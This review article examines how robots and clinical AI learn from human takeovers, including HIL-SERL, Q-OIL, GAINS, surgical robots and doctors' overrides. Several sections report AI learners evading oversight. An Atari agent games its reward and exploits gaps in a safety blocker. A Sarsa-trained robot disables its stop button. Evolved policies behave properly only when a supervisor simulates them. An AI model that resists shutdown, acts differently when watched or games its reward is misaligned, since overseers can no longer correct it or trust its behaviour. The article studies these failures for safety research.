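The supervisor in all these tests was a program based on an already trained optimal policy, and training took 2.5 million steps. A person supervising that many steps at ten decisions a second would have to watch for about 69 hours. The experiments are good evidence for the geometric argument but weak evidence about data efficiency.

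The formal guarantee is also limited to takeovers. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal solution has no more of them than the old policy, which does not imply that it performs the task better. When they built an old policy that contained no information beyond the takeover signal, RIFT barely changed its success rate of nearly 50%. And when the supervisor reacted only to sideways errors, some landers trained with RIFT crashed, because nothing in the supervision discouraged it.

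### HIL-SERL: corrections with a task reward

If someone can define success, the learner does not have to infer the whole task from takeovers. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms this way with their system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on them then gives a reward whenever the camera images show a finished task. It is usually more than 95% accurate.
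2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while the person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. The system saves corrections in two stores, one with the demonstrations and one with all practice, and saves the robot's own actions only in the practice store.
4. Each update draws half its examples from each store, so corrections count for more than their number would suggest. The learner estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action by comparing it with
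$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$
the reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action, and then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values.

Because the values come from rewards, a clumsy correction can help the robot reach the goal once without the robot learning to repeat it permanently. The policies took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation.

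The imitation policies in the table were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of human correction. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
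| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL reached 100% on the paper's other tasks too. Luo and colleagues report an average of 49.7% for imitation, but this includes two tasks on which the imitation policy had no corrections. The average across the ten tasks that used HG-DAgger is 54%.

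Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same reinforcement learner succeeded in 48% of memory card trials and never fitted the dashboard part. It flipped an object in a pan successfully every time, but that movement is so fast that a person could hardly correct it midway. Without demonstrations or corrections, it failed on all three tasks.

This is strong evidence that a few hours of supervised practice can be enough for a robot to learn a hard task on one workbench, but much weaker evidence that the robot is safe. After a hundred trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be up to 3%, and success was measured by finished tasks, not by the absence of dangerous movements. A separate controller also provided part of the safety during practice by limiting the arm's movements on contact.

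HIL-SERL's results in another laboratory were good but weaker. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, ran it on five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. It succeeded 84% of the time on average, with a human takeover rate of 54%. Their own system makes most corrections automatically, by guiding the arm back to a demonstrated path or running a prewritten plan. It succeeded 90% of the time with a takeover rate of 0.8%, though a person still had to be ready to stop the robot.

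### How eight people corrected a robot

Researchers often test these methods with programs that imitate a human supervisor. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic such programs are. Eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The recordings contain about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

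Simulated supervisors usually take over when the robot's current action is bad enough, but real people took over when the robot had made no progress for a while. The quality of its current action hardly predicted a takeover by a real person.

People's corrections were also poor. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps remained to the goal after each action. After a typical human correction, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for the demonstrations people gave separately. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before. Depending on the person, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases.

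These results cast doubt on DAgger's assumption that the expert's answers are right. They also pose a problem for RLIF, because the last action before a takeover may not have caused the trouble.

Q-OIL therefore treats corrections as hints about where to explore. It adds a small bonus $b$ to the value of actions taken during a takeover. An ordinary learner would pass the bonus back to earlier steps and might discover that getting stuck is a good way to earn it. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. One, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns only from the task reward. The other guides the policy and learns from

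$$r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The bonus raises the value of the correction itself but not of the mistakes before it, and it fades as takeovers become rare.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL with real people. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all, and Q-OIL did best. One person then trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

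They also used it to improve a vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. The comparison method copied corrections while learning from the task reward:

| Task | Measure | Comparison method | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Success in 30 trials | 0% | 50% |
| | Takeovers in training | 36 | 17 |
| | Share of steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
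| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Success in 10 trials | 30% | 70% |
| | Share of steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The difference on the backpack task is too large to attribute to luck in testing. Seven successes against three, with ten trials each, is less convincing, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The takeover counts come from one training run per method, so the supervisor's choices could explain some of the difference between methods.

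### When supervisors disagree with themselves

GAINS deals with uncertainty about the timing of takeovers. Zhang and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. When the same person watched the same video again, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second.

The learner in GAINS gets +10 for success and −1 for the step just before a takeover. Because similar actions may or may not provoke a takeover, it estimates the range of possible total rewards, not just their average. Suppose a quick movement succeeds half the time, earning 10, and provokes a takeover the other half, earning −1. Its average is 4.5. A slow movement always succeeds, but 30 steps later, so its reward is discounted to about 4.0. A learner that compares averages would pick the quick movement. On some tasks, GAINS instead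 compares only the worse half of each movement's outcomes, which here are worth −1 and 4.0, so it would pick the slow movement.

In the four simulated tasks, people decided when to take over, but a trained program supplied the corrections. GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials at arranging boxes, the harder of the two box and cube tasks. The paper reports that this was 44% higher than RLIF with an added task reward and 67% higher than HIL-SERL, apparently in percentage points. On two easier tasks, a method that imitated the better actions in its data did about as well as GAINS. When Zhang and colleagues stopped GAINS from choosing actions cautiously, its success rate at arranging boxes fell by 13.4% and there were 28 more safety violations during training.

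GAINS, which also used human corrections, trained real arms to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug. Starting from 20 demonstrations, it passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes, though that rate covers only the latest ten training episodes, averaged over three runs. The paper limits takeovers to between 5 and 15 per simulated episode but gives no totals, so readers can't directly compare the human labour it needs with Q-OIL's.

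The three methods differ in how they use a takeover. GAINS penalises the step before it, Q-OIL rewards the correction, and HIL-SERL does neither. GAINS and Q-OIL, the newer methods, each beat HIL-SERL in their own tests, where HIL-SERL sometimes failed to learn within the allotted practice. But the tests used different robots, tasks and amounts of practice, so it is hard to say which use of takeovers is best.

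### Gallbladder surgery on pig tissue

In surgery, one wrong cut by a robot can permanently injure a patient. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal, in which it clips and then cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. Iversen (2025), in *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos*, counts 17 separate tasks in the sequence.

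SRT-H uses two policies. The upper one takes in camera images and outputs a short instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower one turns the instruction into movements. If the clip applier overshoots the duct, the upper policy can detect the error and output an instruction for moving back.

The robot in *SRT-H* learned from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to the project page. Some showed normal work. In others, the person collecting data deliberately put the robot in a bad position, with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, then showed how to recover. These staged failures serve the same purpose as takeovers, but they cover only the mistakes people thought to stage. The researchers also refined the high-level policy with a version of DAgger that used spoken corrections. Healthcare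 in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* reports that the robot responded to the team's voice commands and learned from them.

The robot completed the whole sequence without a takeover on each of eight gallbladders that it had not trained on. It corrected several of its own errors, including an attempt to clip both tubes at once. It also coped with red dye researchers added to imitate blood. Electronics360 reports that the robot was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

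The gallbladders were outside the body, so the test did not include real bleeding, breathing or a patient who could be harmed. The robot did not perform the rest of the operation, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* notes that it still had "routine help from humans". In January 2026 many of the same researchers published a dataset for training robots on long sequences in this operation (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*).

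Eight successes in a row are impressive for such a long sequence, but they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31%. To complete all 17 tasks in 99% of operations, a robot would have to succeed at each task about 99.94% of the time. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so if robots did all of these operations with a 99% success rate, a surgeon would still need to step in about 7,000 times a year.

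## Whether human takeovers keep people safe

A surgeon who stops a robot before it cuts the wrong duct protects that patient, even if the robot learns nothing from the correction. This is separate from making the robot safer for later patients, when nobody stops it, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

### One rescue counted three times

Suppose a robot lifts 100 boxes and starts to drop 20 of them, and each time a person takes the controls and finishes the lift. The developer could truthfully report 20 accidents prevented, 20 new corrections to train on, and 100 boxes lifted by a robot that was in control 95% of the time, even though the robot would have dropped a fifth of the boxes on its own. Luo and colleagues warn in their survey of self-improving robots that one takeover can count as safety, as training data and as evidence of autonomy, and they recommend recording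 these roles separately.

Mixing up the roles can also spoil the training. If the whole attempt is rewarded after a person rescues a lift, training reinforces the slipping grasp that made the rescue necessary. The survey describes a robot system, TORL-VLA, that prevents this by not crediting the robot's earlier actions for success after a takeover.

A falling takeover rate is ambiguous too. If a robot is about to cause harm in a fraction $f$ of its runs, and the supervisor catches a fraction $c$ of those cases, then

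$$\text{takeovers per run} = fc, \qquad \text{harm per run} = f(1-c).$$

Suppose the robot would have an accident in $f = 20\%$ of runs without a takeover, and the supervisor catches $c = 90\%$ of these cases. In 100 runs, there are 18 takeovers and 2 accidents. Takeovers could later fall to 9 because the robot has improved and $f$ is now 10%, which leaves 1 accident, or because the supervisor has grown bored and $c$ is now 45%, which leaves 11. Since both cases have the same number of takeovers, *Physical AI* recommends logs that record why control changed, what the robot proposed, what it did and how the run ended.

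### Four and a half hours of Atari

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested both claims directly. They defined a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

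1. For 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the learner proposes a catastrophic action, the person replaces it with a safe one and the learner gets a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker trains on the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it lets through as few dangerous actions as possible, at the price of blocking some safe ones.
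3. The Blocker replaces the person for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner had no catastrophes and still became good at the games. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Road Runner was harder because a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points are easier to earn. An early version of the Blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training, when the learner discovered that it could run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not prevent this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker,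 which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A learner that practises for millions of frames is in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, so the Blocker's accuracy on old frames is a poor guide to how long it will keep preventing deaths.

In the Pong experiment, the researchers also measured how much the learner had learned by counting the catastrophic actions it still attempted. Early in training, it attempted one in about every 166 observations. After 200,000 frames, it attempted one in about every 100,000. The penalties had taught it a great deal, but it still made about one attempt every 80 games, so the game was safe only while the blocking continued. The attempts disappeared only when the researchers stopped its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. They attribute the remaining attempts to the network gradually forgetting what it learned about catastrophes once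 these become rare in its experience, so that it has to try them again.

The labour adds up in an awkward way. The time a person has to watch is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, $0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120$ is about 4.4 hours. If the learner had already been fairly safe, with $\rho = 100{,}000$, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which some dangers appear only after long exploration, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

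A data-efficient learner can need more supervision, because it soon stops making the mistakes the Blocker needs to learn from. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge it could need less, because it would reach every danger sooner and the person would not have to wait as long. The two proposals for safer machines, learning from little data and learning from takeovers, do not always support each other.

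### Two hours of watching, 24 seconds of control

One response to the labour problem is to let software decide when a robot needs help. UniIntervene++, the system from Lin and colleagues that needed human control for only 0.8% of its training steps, learns to do this while the robot practises. At each decision point it chooses between the learned policy, a demonstrated path and a prewritten plan. It scores each option by the task reward that follows, minus a small penalty for helping and for taking a long time. The robot also regularly runs without automated help, which shows how good the policy has become.

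On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%. Choosing among the three options at random, with fixed odds, gave a success rate of 75%. The success rate was zero on both tasks that the researchers tried without the prewritten plans, so the saving in human effort depends on someone supplying a workable plan for each task.

A low takeover rate also doesn't mean that the robot needed little supervision. Help, nearly all of it automated, controlled the robot for 56% of the training steps on average. During the 131 minutes of training on the ring task, a person steered the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But someone had to be ready to stop the arm, because an immature policy can put it in unsafe states. A person who so rarely has to act may well be looking away when they are needed.

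Lin and colleagues report success and takeover rates, but no count of collisions or excessive forces. The score that guides the choice of helper has no separate term for them either. An arm that hits the whiteboard hard and then wipes it clean would count as a success. The results are good evidence that software can do much of a supervisor's teaching, but they leave open whether it can also do the supervisor's job of preventing harm.

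### Blaming the wrong moment

People react late. The person supervising Pong took an average of 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, and a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels 40 cm in that time. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down, and they chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. Someone supervising a care robot has neither advantage once the robot has lost its grip on a patient.

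Delayed takeovers also distort what the robot learns. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid hitting a tree but may not learn to stay on the path. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, a takeover two seconds after the mistake comes 20 steps late. A method such as GAINS, which penalises the step just before a takeover, may then penalise a harmless movement instead of the mistake.

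To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of corrections for a simulated humanoid. The average score was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. The measure of runs that ended early was about three times as high with long delays as with short ones. A program acted as the supervisor because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control.

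In their remedy, supervisors rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. The learner then compares pairs of driving segments. A segment that led to a takeover must contain more error than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first. The learner uses many such comparisons to estimate a penalty for each action. It then trains the policy to copy the human corrections and to avoid actions with high penalties everywhere else.

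The table shows how often simulated cars crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side after training on takeovers by real people.

| Driving task | HG-DAgger | With ratings of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

The highway result is impressive, but it used more than 2,200 takeovers and depended on good ratings. With cruder ratings, the failure rate was 58%. The difference at the intersection is small compared with the variation in the results. A car that fails on a third of its drives still needs a supervisor, and even during data collection, some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

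People may also take over later as a robot improves, because they start to trust it to recover from small errors. In the formula for takeovers and harm, $c$ then falls along with $f$, which offsets part of the improvement.

### Protected but lost

An automatic safety filter avoids human delay by checking every command before the robot carries it out. If $h$ is the distance between a gripper and an obstacle, a typical filter requires

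$$\dot h \ge -k h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes. With $k = 2$ per second, a gripper 10 cm away may approach at up to 20 cm per second, and a gripper 1 cm away at up to 2 cm per second. It slows down as it gets closer and, in theory, never touches. If the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

The substitute keeps the arm away from the obstacle but may move it into a position that no demonstration covers. The same shift makes small errors compound in imitation learning, except that here the safety equipment causes the first deviation. A human takeover can have the same effect if the person hands back control with the arm in a position the demonstrations don't cover.

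In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. They used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and gave each the same number of demonstrations in every condition. The table shows the percentage of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

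| Demonstrations and protection | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct paths, filter | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Varied paths without obstacles, filter | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75 | 75 | 90 | 90 |

Without the filter, the policies trained on direct paths hit the obstacle in every run. With it, none of the 240 runs in the table had a collision, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2%. But the filter alone made π0.5 much worse at closing the drawer. It had succeeded in 45% of runs while hitting the obstacle, and with the filter it succeeded in 5%. GR00T moved the sponge slightly more often with the filter than without it.

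Varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance, even when the demonstrators had only taken different routes across an empty table. The filter was still needed, however. When Huang and colleagues switched it off on the sponge task, the π0.5 policy trained on varied paths collided in 20% of runs, and the one trained on paths around obstacles collided in 35%. With obstacles that differed from those in training, the rates were 50% and 65%.

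The filter also protects against less than "no collisions" suggests. It encloses the gripper and the detected obstacle in ellipsoids, so it does not cover the arm's elbow or an object the camera system misses. A worker's moving hand would be a harder test than an object placed on a table.

### Learning rules that resist the stop button

A robot that learns from experience may also learn from being overridden. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed decision processes in which the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose, and found that an agent's response to this depends on its learning rule.

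Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. In the corridor, a supervisor stops it half the time, and a stopped robot earns nothing. The robot can first disable the stop button, at a cost of 1 point. Ignoring discounting, two standard rules give different results:

| Rule | Target for the value of an action | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
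| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_a Q(s',a)$ | 10 | 9 |
| Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action carried out next | 5 | 9 |

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the supervisor will allow it, so the stops do not affect its estimate. Sarsa uses what actually happens next, so it gives the supervised corridor a low value. A robot trained with Sarsa would disable the button. Langlois and Everitt found the same difference between the two rules in a small simulated test with an off switch.

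A variant of Sarsa also ignores overrides if $a'$ is the action the learner's own policy would choose next. HIL-SERL's update has this form, but the theorems do not cover the neural networks it uses. The seemingly minor choice of $a'$ in the training code can therefore determine whether a robot has an incentive to resist its supervisor.

Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, can adapt to oversight in subtler ways. In one test, a supervisor simulated the policy and aborted the real run if the simulated policy exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolved policy behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real run. Q-learning produced a policy that tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. This policy earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably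 preferable because it exposed the flaw.

Training a robot to ignore overrides can also make it ignore other interference with its actions. In another test, the robot could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later actions random. Under the rules that led it to ignore the off switch, the robot also ignored this effect and drank the whisky. A robot trained with such a rule might also fail to avoid damage to its motors.

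The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa rest on strong assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner stores a separate value for each combination.
- Every action is carried out infinitely often in every state. A supervisor who always blocks a dangerous action violates this condition.
- The results describe what happens in the limit, after unlimited learning. For ordinary Sarsa, a stable solution may not exist.
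- The reward depends only on the state and the action carried out. A penalty for being overridden falls outside this assumption and can give even Q-learning a reason to avoid supervision, as with the lander that never lands.

### Doctors and wrong advice

In a clinic, a takeover usually means a doctor rejects a recommendation. This protects the patient only if the doctor reads the recommendation, recognises that it is wrong and chooses something better. Hospital records rarely show how often that happens, because nobody has marked which recommendations were wrong.

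Researchers therefore plant errors in the recommendations that doctors see. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that compared doctors who could consult flawed recommendations from a language model with doctors who could consult error-free ones. The trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, specifies that all the doctors were first trained to evaluate a model's output, and that blinded reviewers scored their answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained doctors to test a nudge against over-reliance. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant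 errors.

Errors should be easier to catch under these conditions than in a hospital, because the doctors had recent training and, in the second trial, half of the recommendations were wrong. Reviewers checked 100 outputs from an AI tool in an emergency department and judged 99 appropriate. A doctor who has just read 99 sound recommendations has much less reason to scrutinise the next one, so even if doctors caught a high proportion of errors in such trials, that would be weak evidence about routine care.

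That emergency department tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the four-week trial, which covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units. Only one unit had the tool. Researchers found no adverse events, and the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. If that rate held, a doctor with a 68% chance of using the tool at the start of a shift would have a 13% chance eight hours later.

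Yesil attributes the drop in use to fatigue, but the number of hours worked does not show whether doctors were tired or were dealing with a busier department or a growing backlog. The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they had not simply lost interest in it. Clinicians also do not always stop using such tools. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot in which 18 of 28 senior physicians used a language model daily and five stopped after first trying it.

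A tool can't mislead doctors or catch their mistakes if they don't open it. A hospital that relies on the tool as a safety check may therefore lose much of that protection late in a shift. Evidence from routine use is still limited. Only eight of the 20 studies reviewed in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* tested a tool in live or prospective settings, and most took place at a single centre.

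### When the override is wrong

Even when doctors do read the advice, their overrides may be a poor signal to train on. Suppose a fraction $e$ of recommendations are wrong, and doctors override a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones and a fraction $w$ of the right ones. The chance that an override points to a real error is

$$P(\text{advice wrong} \mid \text{override}) = \frac{ec}{ec + (1-e)w}.$$

If 10% of recommendations are wrong ($e$), and doctors override 70% of the wrong ones ($c$) and 10% of the right ones ($w$), they override 160 of every 1,000 recommendations, 70 wrong and 90 right. Only 44% of the overrides point to an error. If the system learned to copy all of them, it would correct 70 mistakes and add 90, raising its error rate from 10% to 12%. Developers can learn less from raw overrides as the system improves. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, and $c$ and $w$ stayed the same,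 just 7% of the overrides would point to an error.

When a doctor overrides a recommendation, the patient's outcome does not show who was right, because nobody sees what the rejected treatment would have done. Overrides can also be confounded like any other treatment choice. Advice that is not overridden is ambiguous too, because the doctor may never have opened it, whereas a supervisor who leaves a robot arm alone has at least been watching it.

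*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends separate records of human involvement in operational safety and in decisions about which learned changes to keep. The same separation would suit a hospital. A doctor with a reasonable doubt should be free to override a recommendation at once, since the decision concerns one patient. Training on that override affects every later patient, so independent reviewers should judge the override before it is used. They would also have to sample the recommendations that doctors accepted. In the example, 30 errors remain among 840 accepted recommendations, so reviewers would need to check about 28 for each error they found.
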